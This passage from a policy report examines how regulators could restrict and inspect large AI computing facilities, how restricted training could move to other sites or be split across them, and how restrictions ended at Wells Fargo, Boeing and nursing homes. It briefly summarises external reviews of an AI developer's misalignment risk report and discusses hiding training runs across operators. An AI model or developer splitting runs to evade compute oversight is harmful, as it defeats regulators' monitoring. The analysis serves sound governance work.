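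The White House has backed a looser version of enhanced inspection for the industry. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that six AI companies signed the White House's Accord on Super Intelligence in September. They promised internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary, though Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that the White House was considering binding rules.

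Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't specify who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. Her firm sells such assessments and would gain from stricter standards, but the accord does leave these points undefined. A facility licence should at least bar the firm that designed an operator's job-reporting system from auditing it.

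METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show how much an inspector's conclusions depend on access. In May, METR (2026) agreed that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Anthropic's models automating research, but it relied on evidence from outside the company's report and would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. A second reader can also catch small errors. METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no".

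The October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied entirely on an internal version of the company's August report. The reviewers called their work "relatively lightweight." Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not, and it made no redactions. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough. They considered the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Reviewers can't discover what a company's account leaves out if they see nothing else, though they can still criticise its reasoning.

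Two weeks later METR published the results of a review with much deeper access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk had been low in July, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The public can't fully check that judgment, because in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the details could help other developers. METR was free to disclose the redactions and describe in general terms what was missing.

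Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, isn't independent enough, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't withdraw. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges is right about authority, and a licence would fix that problem because an operator can't withdraw a government inspector's authority. For the same reason, the operator should only be able to propose redactions, and the regulator should decide on them. Still, METR has published conclusions that were awkward for Anthropic, which suggests the arrangement has some value.

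In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Like the accord and the evaluators at Anthropic, the law covers developers, so an operator that only rents out accelerators would need separate inspectors. A 180-day restriction could also end before a yearly audit began.

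### Finding enough inspectors

If a country licensed 20 large clusters and put two resident inspectors in each, it would need 40 inspectors. An intensive inspection on the scale of Pilgrim's would need another 20 people for three weeks, plus time to prepare and write it up. If three operators needed one in the same month, the regulator would have to delay two of the inspections or send smaller teams.

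Funding should be the easier part. The NRC recovers most of its budget from the companies it regulates, and an AI regulator could do the same. A fee of one cent per accelerator-hour would raise about $8.8 million a year from the hypothetical facility alone, enough for 29 inspectors at a full cost of $300,000 each. If passed on to tenants, the fee would add 0.5% to a rent of $2 per accelerator-hour.

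Qualified inspectors will be harder to find. An inspector has to know what a large training run looks like in a scheduling log, and most people with that knowledge work for the companies they would be inspecting. Ordinary pay scales in the US civil service stop below $200,000, far less than a senior AI engineer can earn. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, has said that evaluators need expertise in the particular systems they assess, and that their methods are so inconsistent that results are hard to compare.

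Regulators could license outside firms to do some of the work, as Amodei suggests for testing models. But from 2028 those firms will also have audits to do in Illinois, and the operators they inspect may be future clients. The regulator should choose the firm and pay it out of the fees, so that an auditor doesn't lose its next contract by writing a harsh report. Anthropic aims to have a proposal by December 15, 2026, on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

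AI can do much of the reading. In its wider search, Anthropic used a simple scan to cut 481 million transcripts to 9.2 million and had Claude review those. A regulator could sort job logs and messages the same way, preferably with a model whose developer isn't a tenant of the facility. The regulator should first plant some false records to see how many the model catches. Someone would still have to check in the machine hall that the logs matched what was running there.

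## When restricted work moves to another facility

If the operator of the invented facility refuses a customer, removes a tenant or turns down an oversized job, the work can move to a facility that the restriction doesn't cover. Such moves can weaken any restriction on a single site, even if everyone there obeys it. Inspectors can confirm that the invented facility is obeying its restrictions, but they can't see what its former tenants do elsewhere.

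### Where the work can go

The easiest place to move restricted work is another site that the same operator owns. The tenant keeps its contract and the operator keeps the revenue. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes a dedicated network that connects the company's Fairwater data centres and lets Microsoft assign AI work across all of them. For an operator with such a network, moving a job to another state may be a routine scheduling decision.

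Moving to a competitor takes longer because the tenant has to negotiate a contract, transfer its data and find enough free accelerators. If the regulator also licenses the competitor, it keeps its authority over the work and can demand job records from the new site. The regulator has no right to enter a site abroad, but it may still have some power over the company that owns the site, the developer that rents it, or the supply of chips.

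There is plenty of capacity outside any one facility. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the five best-resourced AI developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. Other customers were using much of the rest, so the estimate doesn't show how quickly a displaced tenant could find 20,000 accelerators. But the tenant might need only one new landlord. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) calculates that the largest site could complete that many runs every month.

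### When displacement defeats the purpose

A regulator might cap training because it fears what one tenant's next model could do. The tenant would need 58 days to reach 10^25 FLOP on the 5,000 accelerators that the sample letter allows, but only about two weeks on 20,000 rented from a competing facility. If the tenant moves, the cap delays the run only by the time the move takes, and the regulator may no longer be able to monitor it.

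If the regulator's concern is the operator's poor record-keeping, moving the work to another operator can help. A tenant that leaves for an operator with complete job records comes under better supervision, and the lost revenue gives the first operator a reason to fix its software. This works only if the new operator's controls are better. Customers that want to avoid scrutiny will look for the operator that asks the fewest questions, so the regulator should check where departing customers go.

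At the invented facility, nobody yet knows whether the missing reports came from a software fault or a tenant's request. Until the audit settles that, the regulator should follow any tenant connected with the unreported jobs if it moves to another facility. It has no reason to follow a university that leaves only because of the disruption.

### How far a training run can spread

A developer can also divide one training run among several sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) calls this distributed training if one organisation coordinates it, and decentralised training if many contributors pool their computers without a central coordinator.

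The largest companies already train across sites. Kryś and colleagues give GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 as examples, although the distances between the data centres are not public. An executive quoted in Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes the Fairwater network as several sites supporting one training job. The two sites in the title are roughly 700 miles apart, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*

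Companies split training runs across sites mainly because it is hard to get enough electricity in one place. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* models a hypothetical 10-gigawatt run across 23 sites joined by 4,800 km of optical fibre. Dividing the run would lengthen it by at most 5%, and the network would add less than 1% to construction costs. But each link would need 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable, and nobody has built anything on this scale. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer a single campus when they can get the power, since extra sites bring more equipment failures, harder engineering and more permits.

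Sites with ordinary connections have to exchange data less often. In 2023 researchers introduced a method called DiLoCo, in which each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before it shares anything. The sites then combine their changes:

> average change = sum over all sites of (weights at the last exchange − the site's weights now) ÷ number of sites

An optimiser uses this average to update the shared model, and every site continues from the updated model. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that sites can take up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality. The loss grows with the number of sites. Going from one site to eight had the same effect as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5, and a simple extrapolation to 10,000 sites gives a factor of six.

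The original method made every site wait for the slowest one. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google, describes a version that removes this wait. A central program merges updates as soon as a minimum number of sites have reported, and gives more weight to sites that have processed more data. Douillard reports in *Decoupled DiLoCo* (2026) that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model this way across four US regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. Models trained with the method averaged 64.1% on benchmark tests, compared with 64.4% for conventional training.

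Google also simulated frequent hardware failures, and the new method spent 88% of its time on useful training, compared with 27% for the conventional one. Developers therefore have a good reason, unrelated to regulation, to divide a run between sites, and a regulator can't treat a run as suspicious just because it uses more than one.

Separate organisations can also train a model together. *From Pilots to Production* (2026) describes a system that three US nuclear weapons laboratories used to train models on their combined proprietary data. The model weights moved between the laboratories while the raw data stayed in place. The three laboratories belong to one government agency and had agreed to cooperate, but rival cloud companies might not agree to do so.

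Training over the ordinary internet remains far behind. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) trained a 72-billion-parameter model on 1.1 trillion tokens with at least 70 participants, at most 20 of whom contributed to any one update. After every 20 minutes of computing, participants exchanged data for 70 seconds, so the chips were busy about 94.5% of the time. *Agora* (2026) used 330 machines, most with consumer graphics cards, to train an 8.6-billion-parameter model in 40 days, with 63% of the efficiency of a conventional cluster.

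Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP to train, by the usual formula. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly a thousand times more. The compute used for training over the internet has been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with about fivefold for frontier training. Yet Epoch AI doubts that internet projects will catch up this decade, because they would struggle to gather enough chips.

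The gap is much narrower if the regulator sets a low cap. Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of 10^25 FLOP. If the trend of 20-fold annual growth continues, which it may not, a similar project would reach 10^25 FLOP in the spring of 2027. For a 180-day order imposed now, the more pressing risk is still a large run at another professional data centre, or at several owned by one company.

### Binding the operator or the developer

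Heim and colleagues aim their proposals at the legal entity that owns the data centres rather than at the buildings. A restriction on that entity would stop the operator from moving restricted work to its other sites, provided the order applies one limit to all the sites combined. If the limit applied to each site separately, an operator with three linked sites, each allowed to train on 5,000 accelerators, could use 15,000 in one run and reach 9.3 × 10^25 FLOP in 180 days, three times what the sample letter allows.

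The operator could fairly object that it has done nothing wrong at its other sites. The order could leave their existing business alone and bar them only from accepting work displaced from the restricted site or joining that site in a larger run. The order is harder to enforce against foreign subsidiaries, so the licence should make the parent company responsible for them from the start. Even then, a tenant could still move its work to a competitor.

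An order that binds the developer still applies when the work moves to another facility. If the developer is a domestic company, the order can apply even when that facility is abroad. The developer knows which weights a run started from and how much computing went into them at earlier sites, while a facility's operator often doesn't. However, a regulator that can license only facilities can't issue such an order, so the law would have to cover developers as well. A foreign developer with no domestic business could ignore the order and lose only its access to domestic chips.

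The regulator would also need a way to check what the developer reports. Ansari found that the EU, the US and Britain all relied on developers' own figures for training compute, with no independent technical check. Operators' job records could provide that check, which is a good reason to regulate operators as well as developers.

Whom the order binds should depend on the cause of the breach. If one building's scheduling software was at fault, binding that site is enough. If head office wrote the software or told staff to leave jobs out, the order should cover all of the operator's sites. If the breach was a dangerous training run, the order should bind the developer and be supported by records from every operator that serves that developer.

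### A register and combined reports

Another operator can't refuse a barred tenant if it doesn't know about the restriction. A shared register would list each restriction, whom it binds and when it ends. Licensed operators would have to check it before signing a large tenant or starting a large job. The law must also specify what an entry means for the tenant. A tenant barred for hiding jobs could lose the right to train at any licensed site, while one that lost access through the operator's fault should be free to move to any other site.

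An error in a register of restricted operators and barred tenants would do far more harm than an error at one facility, because it could shut a company out of the whole licensed market. The public part of the register should therefore list only restricted operators. Compliance staff at other operators could see the names of barred tenants, and an entry would lapse unless a prompt hearing confirmed it.

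The register covers only known offenders. The regulator has to combine reports from different operators to notice a large run divided among them. Suppose a developer rents 4,000 accelerators from each of four operators. Each operator sees a customer below a 5,000-accelerator limit, but the developer has 16,000 in total. The developer may be running four unrelated projects, so the regulator has grounds to ask questions but not to impose a penalty.

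Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, argue that combining reports would be practical. They assume that fewer than ten cloud companies can host a frontier training run. Those companies already collect most of the data needed, and could send it to a central body with customers identified by code instead of name. Seferis and Fist would count the system a success even if it only stretched a hidden run to three years or more, by which time the frontier would have advanced.

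Their argument depends on that short list of companies. As training over slower links improves, smaller operators become useful too, and a reporting system limited to the largest companies would miss them. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, recommends adding measures such as chip tracking, forensic accounting and whistleblowing. Scher and Thiergart also think tracking chips is more reliable than searching for secret data centres, partly because many sites can act as one.

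During a restriction, operators would have to report at least weekly, because a forbidden run could finish between one monthly report and the next.

### Other governments

A move abroad is the hardest case, because the regulator needs another government to act. Heim and colleagues say their scheme's success depends on several countries adopting it, since AI work could otherwise move to places with weaker oversight.

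The United States has some leverage without an agreement. Its export rules apply to foreign data centres that use American chips, and the November rule on remote access covers some of their customers. Sites with other chips are generally smaller. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Huawei's data centre in Horinger, in northern China, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

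A foreign site too small for a frontier training run could still be large enough for a run that the regulator has forbidden. Lee expected Colossus 2 to be capable of more than 40 GPT-4-scale runs a month by the end of 2026. A site with 7% of that capacity could complete about three a month, if its chips trained as efficiently. Each run would take roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the cap in the sample order.

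Recognition would mean one government enforces another's restriction at its own facilities. The first regulator could send a notice with a summary of its evidence, and the second could impose a matching limit for 30 days while it reviewed the case. A longer limit would need a decision under the second country's law. Some governments would refuse because they wanted the business or because they suspected that the restriction was meant to protect a company in the first country.

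Scher and Thiergart point out that when fewer countries have large amounts of AI computing, fewer governments have to take part. Lawfare suggests that a system for verifying how companies use chips might appear first at the national level. Starting nationally makes sense here, because a government can hardly ask others to recognise its restrictions before it has a working licence.

### Secrecy, competition and privacy

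Developers will object that combined reports reveal commercial secrets. A rival who saw a sudden rise in a company's computing could infer that it had started training its next model. Customer codes protect small tenants well, but so few companies rent 20,000 accelerators that anyone in the industry could guess which company a code stands for. For the largest developers, secrecy depends on the regulator limiting who can read the reports and keeping attackers out.

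Competition law is a more serious obstacle if operators share the information among themselves. Seferis and Fist suggest that they could do so voluntarily before any central body exists. But several large cloud companies also develop AI models, and sharing the information would show them how much computing their competitors use. Operators that jointly refused a customer could also be accused of a boycott. Both problems shrink if each operator reports only to the regulator and turns customers away because a law requires it.

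Heim and colleagues expect their proposals to have only a limited effect on competition, because they cover only the few providers that can host very large jobs and customers whose work costs tens of millions of dollars or more. This limit should spare small firms the paperwork, but a start-up that needs its first large cluster may still find that every operator is now wary of unfamiliar names. The regulator could help by confirming within a few days that a company has no restrictions against it.

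Privacy is easier to protect, since the reports need only account totals. A threshold of 1,000 accelerators would keep most universities and hospitals out of the reports. Foreign customers may still dislike an American agency knowing how much computing they rent, and Heim and colleagues warn that foreign public bodies might avoid American providers for that reason. Governments that recognise one another's restrictions could exchange only the entries on restricted companies, without sharing other customers' totals.

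### If the largest tenant leaves

Suppose the hypothetical facility's largest tenant, with 20,000 accelerators, moves to a competitor a week after the restrictions begin. The table assumes that each restriction applies only to the original site.

| Restriction | At the original facility | For the tenant at its new site |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on new customers | Still works, and costs the operator more | No effect |
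| Training cap | Still binds the other 199 tenants | No effect |
| Bar on the tenant | Only prevents its return | No effect |
| Enhanced inspection | Continues, with less access to the tenant's evidence | No effect |
| Written commitments | Still apply to the operator | No effect, because the tenant never signed |

The restrictions aimed at the operator's weak controls survive the move, and the ban on new customers becomes more demanding. At $2 an hour each, the empty accelerators would cost the operator about $173 million over 180 days, and it couldn't rent them to new customers. Existing tenants could rent at most about 16,000 of them under the 120% ceiling on their growth.

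The move could make it harder for the audit to account for the unreported jobs, because the tenant may take its logs and its engineers' knowledge with it. The regulator should order the tenant to preserve its records and answer questions after it leaves, since a letter to the operator can't impose those duties on the tenant.

If the training cap was meant to limit the developer renting the facility's compute, it fails once the developer moves its training elsewhere. To keep the limit in force, the regulator would have to issue an order that binds the developer directly, enter it in the register and require the new operator to send weekly records. If the new site is abroad, the regulator can rely only on the order against the developer until that country's government agrees to help.

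The tenant could also train a model above the cap elsewhere, then return to the original facility and serve the model to its users there. The sample restrictions would allow this, because they limit training but not inference, and the tenant still counts as an existing customer. The order should therefore require tenants to declare where they trained any large model they bring in and how much computing the training took. It should also let the regulator refuse a model whose training broke an order at another site.

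## How restrictions end, and what they have achieved in other industries

The longer a restriction lasts, the more tenants will move their work elsewhere. A regulator should therefore decide at the start what will end it, and long restrictions in other industries show how hard that can be. Three American examples are a limit on the size of the bank Wells Fargo, a limit on how many 737 MAX aircraft Boeing could build, and a rule that stops government payments for new residents at failing nursing homes. In all three cases, the companies also faced other pressures, so it is hard to tell how much the restriction achieved.

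### Wells Fargo's asset cap

In 2016 the public learned that Wells Fargo employees had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. More scandals followed in the bank's car-loan and mortgage businesses. The Federal Reserve's *Order to Cease and Desist* (February 2, 2018) then capped the bank's total assets at their level on the last day of 2017, about $1.95 trillion. The Fed measured compliance by averaging assets over two quarters, so a brief rise would not cause a breach. The bank could still carry on any kind of business within the cap.

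Wells Fargo consented to the order and gave up its right to a hearing. To have the cap removed, it had to complete four steps:

1. Within 60 days, submit plans for better oversight by its board and better control of risk.
2. Obtain the Fed's written acceptance of the plans.
3. Carry out the plans and pass a review by outside experts acceptable to the Fed.
4. Obtain written confirmation that it had met every condition.

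The order called for the outside review by the end of September 2018, and executives told investors they expected to finish that year. The Fed did not lift the cap until June 3, 2025.

Part of the delay was Wells Fargo's own fault. The Fed rejected the bank's first plan in 2018, and the bank did not submit a replacement until 2020. The outside review reached the Fed in 2024, according to Bloomberg (2025). The bank also kept discovering new problems. Levitt's *Wells Fargo executives plot life after $36 billion punishment* describes a branch manager who opened a closet and found a mound of unopened deposit bags. The bank hired thousands of people to improve its controls, and internal panels scored each repair out of 100. But the order was also vague, and the two sides spent months agreeing on what it meant to "adopt and implement" a plan.

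An earlier restriction on the same bank ended much faster. In 2016 Wells Fargo twice failed a review of its "living will", a plan for winding the bank down in an emergency, and the Fed barred it from making certain acquisitions. The bank submitted a better plan within months and won approval. A single document is far easier to fix and judge than risk management at a company with more than 200,000 employees.

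### What the cap cost, and whom it hurt

Estimates of the profits Wells Fargo lost because of its asset cap rose from about $4 billion in Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo asset cap has hit bank hard* (2020) to about $39 billion when the cap ended. They assume that without the cap Wells Fargo would have grown as its competitors did. *Wells Fargo’s seven-year freeze sees rivals surge ahead* reports that other large American banks increased their assets by between 18.5% and 141.8% while the cap was in place. Including what the bank spent on fixing its problems would raise the estimates, but they may be too high because a bank recovering from a scandal might have grown slowly even without a cap.

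Some evidence suggests that Wells Fargo would have lost business even without the cap. Yang (2021), in *Trust as an Entry Barrier*, compared places with more and less exposure to the scandal and found that borrowers in the more exposed places became more likely to get mortgages from fintech lenders, which are newer, technology-based competitors to banks. These borrowers seem to have left because they no longer trusted banks. A simple comparison of Wells Fargo before and after 2018 would wrongly attribute some of those losses to the cap.

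The cap also affected customers who had nothing to do with the scandal. In the cap's first months, the bank drove out $15 billion of deposits from other financial institutions, according to *Wells Fargo cuts deposits to meet Fed order*. Small businesses fared worse in April 2020, when the government began offering them forgivable pandemic loans through banks, first come, first served. The programme opened on a Friday, and by Sunday night Wells Fargo had received as many applications as it believed it could accept under the cap, about $10 billion, Axios reported in *Wells Fargo's small business surprise* (2020).

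Three days later the Federal Reserve (2020) stopped counting these loans against the cap, provided the bank gave up the benefits it earned from them. But by the time the first $349 billion of the programme ran out about a week later, Wells Fargo had arranged only around $120 million.

Granja, Makridis and colleagues (2022), in *Did the paycheck protection program hit the target*, found that Wells Fargo held 6.5% of the small-business loan market by value but made 0.038% of the program's first-round loans. After allowing for size, staffing and experience with the agency running the program, the bank still scored 0.52 lower than expected on an index that runs from −0.5 to 0.5. They attribute this to the cap.

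Their other figures give some reason for caution. Capital One, which had no asset cap, made 0.022% of first-round loans despite holding 2.8% of the market, so a large bank could lend far less than its market share would predict even without a cap. A statistical adjustment for a single bank also can't separate the effect of the cap from the effect of anything else unusual about that bank. Wells Fargo largely caught up in the second round. Over both rounds it made 4.1% of the loans by number, close to its normal 4.3%, though only 2.1% by value.

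Other studies cover enforcement orders at many banks, although most of these orders are milder than an asset cap. Manser's *Essays on Banking* found that such orders reduced local competition and made rival banks more stable. *The Life Cycle of a Bank Enforcement Action* (An, Bushman and colleagues, 2021) found that banks lent significantly more to minority homebuyers after an order ended. Supervision may have improved the banks' lending practices, but regulators end orders when a bank has recovered, and a recovered bank may lend more for other reasons.

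### Whether Wells Fargo's conduct changed

*Statement on Wells Fargo Asset Cap Termination by Governor Michael S. Barr* (Barr, 2025) credits the bank's repairs to focused management, strong board oversight and strict supervision. The asset cap was only one part of that supervision. When the Federal Reserve (2018) imposed it, Wells Fargo also agreed to replace four directors. The bank later paid billions of dollars in penalties and hired a new chief executive from outside. We cannot observe how the bank would have responded to these other pressures and changes without the cap.

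The cap gave Wells Fargo's managers a strong reason to fix the bank's problems, but it could not ensure that they did so quickly or well. Charlie Scharf, who became chief executive in 2019, said he spent more than half his time building the controls that regulators wanted, according to American Banker's *Wells Fargo's asset cap is turning 5. How will it end?*. Yet regulators fined the bank $250 million in 2021 over continuing problems in its mortgage business, and in 2022 it agreed to a $3.7 billion settlement with the federal consumer finance regulator.

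Other banks noticed the Wells Fargo order. An analyst told American Banker that almost any bank would "go to the ends of the earth" to avoid the same punishment. When Citigroup's chief executive gave a vague answer in October 2024 about whether her bank was under a secret cap, its shares fell 5% before she could deny it. But that same month, another federal regulator capped TD Bank's assets, Inside Mortgage Finance reported. TD had continued failing to stop money laundering for more than five years after the Wells Fargo order, so the order evidently did not deter every bank.

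### Boeing's production limit

On January 5, 2024, a panel blew out of the side of a 737 MAX 9 flown by Alaska Airlines. Investigators found that the aircraft had left Boeing's factory without the four bolts meant to hold the panel in place. Later that month the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) barred Boeing from raising 737 MAX production above 38 aircraft a month until it had fixed its quality control.

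The FAA could easily count finished aircraft, but it also had to judge how well Boeing was building them. It put more inspectors in the factory and at Spirit AeroSystems, which made the fuselages. In a six-week audit, Boeing failed 33 of 89 product checks. The company produced a repair plan in May 2024, and the FAA followed six measures of progress:

- the proficiency of employees
- hours of rework on each aircraft
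- hours spent correcting suppliers' defects
- shortages of parts
- jobs still unfinished when an aircraft left the factory
- quality in the final checks before delivery

In October 2025, after its inspectors had reviewed the production lines, the FAA allowed Boeing to raise production to 42 a month. Boeing planned to go to 47 next and to leave at least six months between increases. The FAA had also begun to let Boeing certify its own new aircraft again, with the agency and the company taking alternate weeks.

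It is hard to credit the limit with much of the improvement, because Boeing was building fewer than the permitted 38 aircraft a month for most of the first 16 months. The company had slowed its assembly line to deal with defects, and a strike stopped it for about seven weeks in late 2024. Boeing also had a new chief executive and was facing a criminal case and angry customers. The limit probably helped mainly by making future growth in production depend on quality. Airlines such as Southwest and Ryanair had to scale back their growth because aircraft arrived late, but the slowdown and the strike caused much of that delay too.

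An AI regulator should check whether a limit constrains the facility before treating compliance as progress. If the largest run at the invented facility normally used 3,000 accelerators, a cap of 5,000 would change nothing, and six months of perfect compliance would be very little evidence of progress.

### Payment denials at nursing homes

The US government pays for much of the country's nursing-home care through Medicare, mainly for older people, and Medicaid, for people with low incomes. When a home breaks federal standards, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) or the state can refuse to pay for new residents. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Title 42* makes this compulsory if the home still falls short three months after the inspection, or if its last three standard inspections all found substandard care. CMS can also act earlier. It must give 15 days' notice, or two days'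 if residents are in immediate jeopardy, according to WHCA (2026), a trade association in Washington State.

A payment denial resembles a ban on new customers, except that the nursing home may still admit people. Palmetto GBA's *Skilled Nursing Facility Payment Bans or Denial of Payment for New Admissions* (2022) explains that the home is liable for the cost unless it warns the new resident before admission that Medicare won't pay. A resident who moves in despite that warning may have to pay the bill.

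CMS uses fines much more often than any other sanction. *Just a Slap on the Wrist* (Schumacher, 2026) counted 8,402 fines in 2023, 74% of all sanctions. The other 3,000 or so included payment denials and compulsory staff training.

The most detailed evidence on repeat offenders is old. *Nursing Homes* (2007), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO, tracked compliance from 2000 to 2005 at 63 homes with a history of harming residents. Almost half moved in and out of compliance, and eight did so at least seven times. For more than half of the payment denials, the home had three months to correct its problems first, and it avoided the denial if it met the standards in time. Even among denials that CMS classed as immediate, 60% began one to two months after inspectors cited the home.

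The GAO chose these homes for their bad records, so their responses are weak evidence of how an average home would respond. Enforcement has also changed in some places. *CMS Accelerates Denial of Payment Remedy for Harm Level Citations* (Lips, 2020) reported that Minnesota would impose denials of payment faster from March 2020 when residents had suffered actual harm, after a CMS regional office gave instructions to several Midwestern states.

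Researchers still don't know whether payment denials improve later care. Schumacher points out that little research exists even on fines, for reasons that apply equally to denials. Bad care leads to sanctions, so the two appear together in the data even if sanctions work. Sanctioned homes also differ from others in ways that researchers can't fully measure, and CMS often imposes several sanctions at once. The Midwestern change might have allowed a useful comparison with other states, but it took effect just as the pandemic reached nursing homes.

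Financial sanctions may also harm the people they are meant to protect, because a nursing home that is short of money may cut staff. Schumacher (2026), in *The effect of civil money penalties on the financial performance*, found that larger fines were associated with lower profit margins in 87,249 yearly records from nursing homes. The study covered fines, but payment denials also reduce a home's income.

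### Four ways to end a restriction

| How it ends | Example | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a fixed date | The 180-day limit in the sample letter | Everyone can plan for it | It ends even if nothing has improved |
| When the company passes a test | Reinspection of a nursing home | It rewards quick repairs | The company may improve only for the test |
| After independent validation | Wells Fargo's outside reviews | Reviewers can examine causes | It can take years |
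| In steps | Boeing's increase from 38 to 42 aircraft a month | The regulator can watch how the company copes | Each step needs another decision |

A regulator can require reviews both before and after it lifts a restriction. Wells Fargo's order required one outside review before its asset cap came off and a second to assess whether the improvements were effective and sustainable. The Federal Reserve lifted the cap but kept the rest of the order in place (*Wells Fargo is no longer subject to the asset growth restriction*, 2025). It ended the whole order nine months later, after the second review (Federal Reserve, 2026). The interval gave it some time to see how the bank behaved once it could grow.

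The order in which a regulator relaxes its limits matters more for AI than for banking or aircraft manufacturing. A bank that grows too fast can sell assets, and Boeing can slow its assembly line again, but nobody can undo a training run once the developer has copied the finished model elsewhere. The regulator of a cluster should therefore allow new customers and more inference first, and large training runs last.

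### Ending too early and ending too late

The best evidence on lifting restrictions early comes from nursing homes that repeatedly corrected their problems for long enough to satisfy inspectors, then fell out of compliance again. In banking, N26 had further compliance lapses after its customer cap, and India's central bank judged some of Kotak's repairs "not sustained". A test on one day can't detect this kind of failure, so a regulator should also require a period of good performance before lifting restrictions.

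Some critics thought the Fed had lifted Wells Fargo's asset cap too early, even after seven years. House Financial Services Committee Democrats urged it to reverse the decision and pointed to more recent misconduct, including a matter that led to a $35 million fine. Banking Dive reported that the Fed's governors had voted unanimously to remove the cap. It is too soon to tell who was right. Rapid growth is a hard test of new controls, and The Daily Upside's *Freed from Asset Cap, Wells Fargo Ramps up Lending* reports that loans in the corporate and investment bank rose 14% in the three months through December 2025.

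The argument that the cap lasted too long is stronger. Most of the Fed's detailed demands were confidential, so for years nobody outside the Fed and the bank could tell how close Wells Fargo was to meeting them. David Zaring, a law professor at the Wharton School, called the Fed's handling "problematically untransparent". The head of a trade group for large banks asked how stopping Wells Fargo from opening more branches made it safer. The Fed's defenders can answer that the bank's repairs were inadequate and that, with a deadline, the cap would have ended before the bank was ready.

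Both sides have a point, but Todd Phillips, a former lawyer at the federal deposit insurer, identified a deeper problem. The Fed risked another scandal if it lifted the cap and lost almost nothing by keeping it. An AI regulator would have the same incentive to leave restrictions in place. Requiring it to publish its reasons at each renewal, and to list exactly what the operator still has to do, would discourage delay.

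### Exit conditions for the invented facility

The sample letter stays in effect until an audit has accounted for every unreported job. That test is reasonable for a letter that lasts a few months, but it covers only past jobs. The operator could explain all of them and still have software that will miss the next one. A formal order that replaces the letter and adds a ban on new customers could set these steps, with illustrative numbers.

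| Step | What the operator must show | What the regulator then allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The audit accounts for every unreported job, including who ordered it and where any resulting model is now | New customers and unrestricted growth in inference |
| 2 | The repaired software reports 60 test jobs in a row, and records explain at least 98% of accelerator-hours for 30 days | Training on up to 10,000 accelerators, with no run above 10^25 FLOP |
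| 3 | Records stay complete for another 60 days, and a second auditor finds that the controls still work | Training without a special cap |
| 4 | Six more months pass without a serious reporting failure | Normal inspections |

The limit of 10^25 FLOP in the second step is necessary because 10,000 accelerators could exceed it in about 29 days, well before the second auditor finished.

The number of test jobs needed depends on how sure the regulator wants to be. Software that misses 5% of jobs would pass 60 tests about 4.6% of the time, since 0.95^60 ≈ 0.046. Inspectors would need about 300 tests to be equally confident of catching software that misses only 1%. The tests should resemble the jobs that went missing, since software may record small jobs correctly and mislabel large ones. A one-hour test on 5,000 accelerators would cost $10,000 at $2 per accelerator-hour, so 60 tests would cost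 $600,000.

These tests are of little use if the operator hid the jobs on purpose. In that case, the order should also require the operator to take the managers responsible off reporting duties.

The regulator should publish the conditions on the first day and answer each application within 21 days. If it refuses an application, it should state what is missing. If it misses the deadline, an independent hearing officer should decide within two weeks, and the restriction should stay in force until then. A facility that ran a large unreported job at any stage would have to start again from the first stage.

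### When to suspend the facility

Wells Fargo's order warned that the Fed could impose further limits if progress was not satisfactory, but did not define satisfactory progress. An AI order should be more specific. These events would justify suspension:

- **Immediately:** the operator falsifies records, refuses to admit inspectors, or knowingly allows a training run above the cap.
- **After a hearing within five working days:** the operator commits a second serious breach after a written warning, even through carelessness.
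- **After 180 days:** the operator still has no acceptable repair plan and can't give a good reason. The regulator should have stopped all training at the site after 90 days.

An operator that reports a delay and keeps making progress should not face suspension merely because the repair is hard.

The threat of suspension also has to be believable. CMS can terminate a nursing home's participation in Medicare and Medicaid, but it did so over quality problems at only two of the 63 homes in the GAO's review. Officials worried that residents would have no other home nearby and that moving would harm them. In some cases CMS postponed the termination date, which gave the home more time to avoid termination. The worst homes therefore had little reason to fear it.

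A hospital that relies on an AI service could put a regulator in the same position. The licence should require the operator to arrange backup capacity for essential services in advance. When the regulator orders a suspension, training could stop at once and inference 72 hours later, unless the model being served is the danger.

### Seven years in banking and in AI

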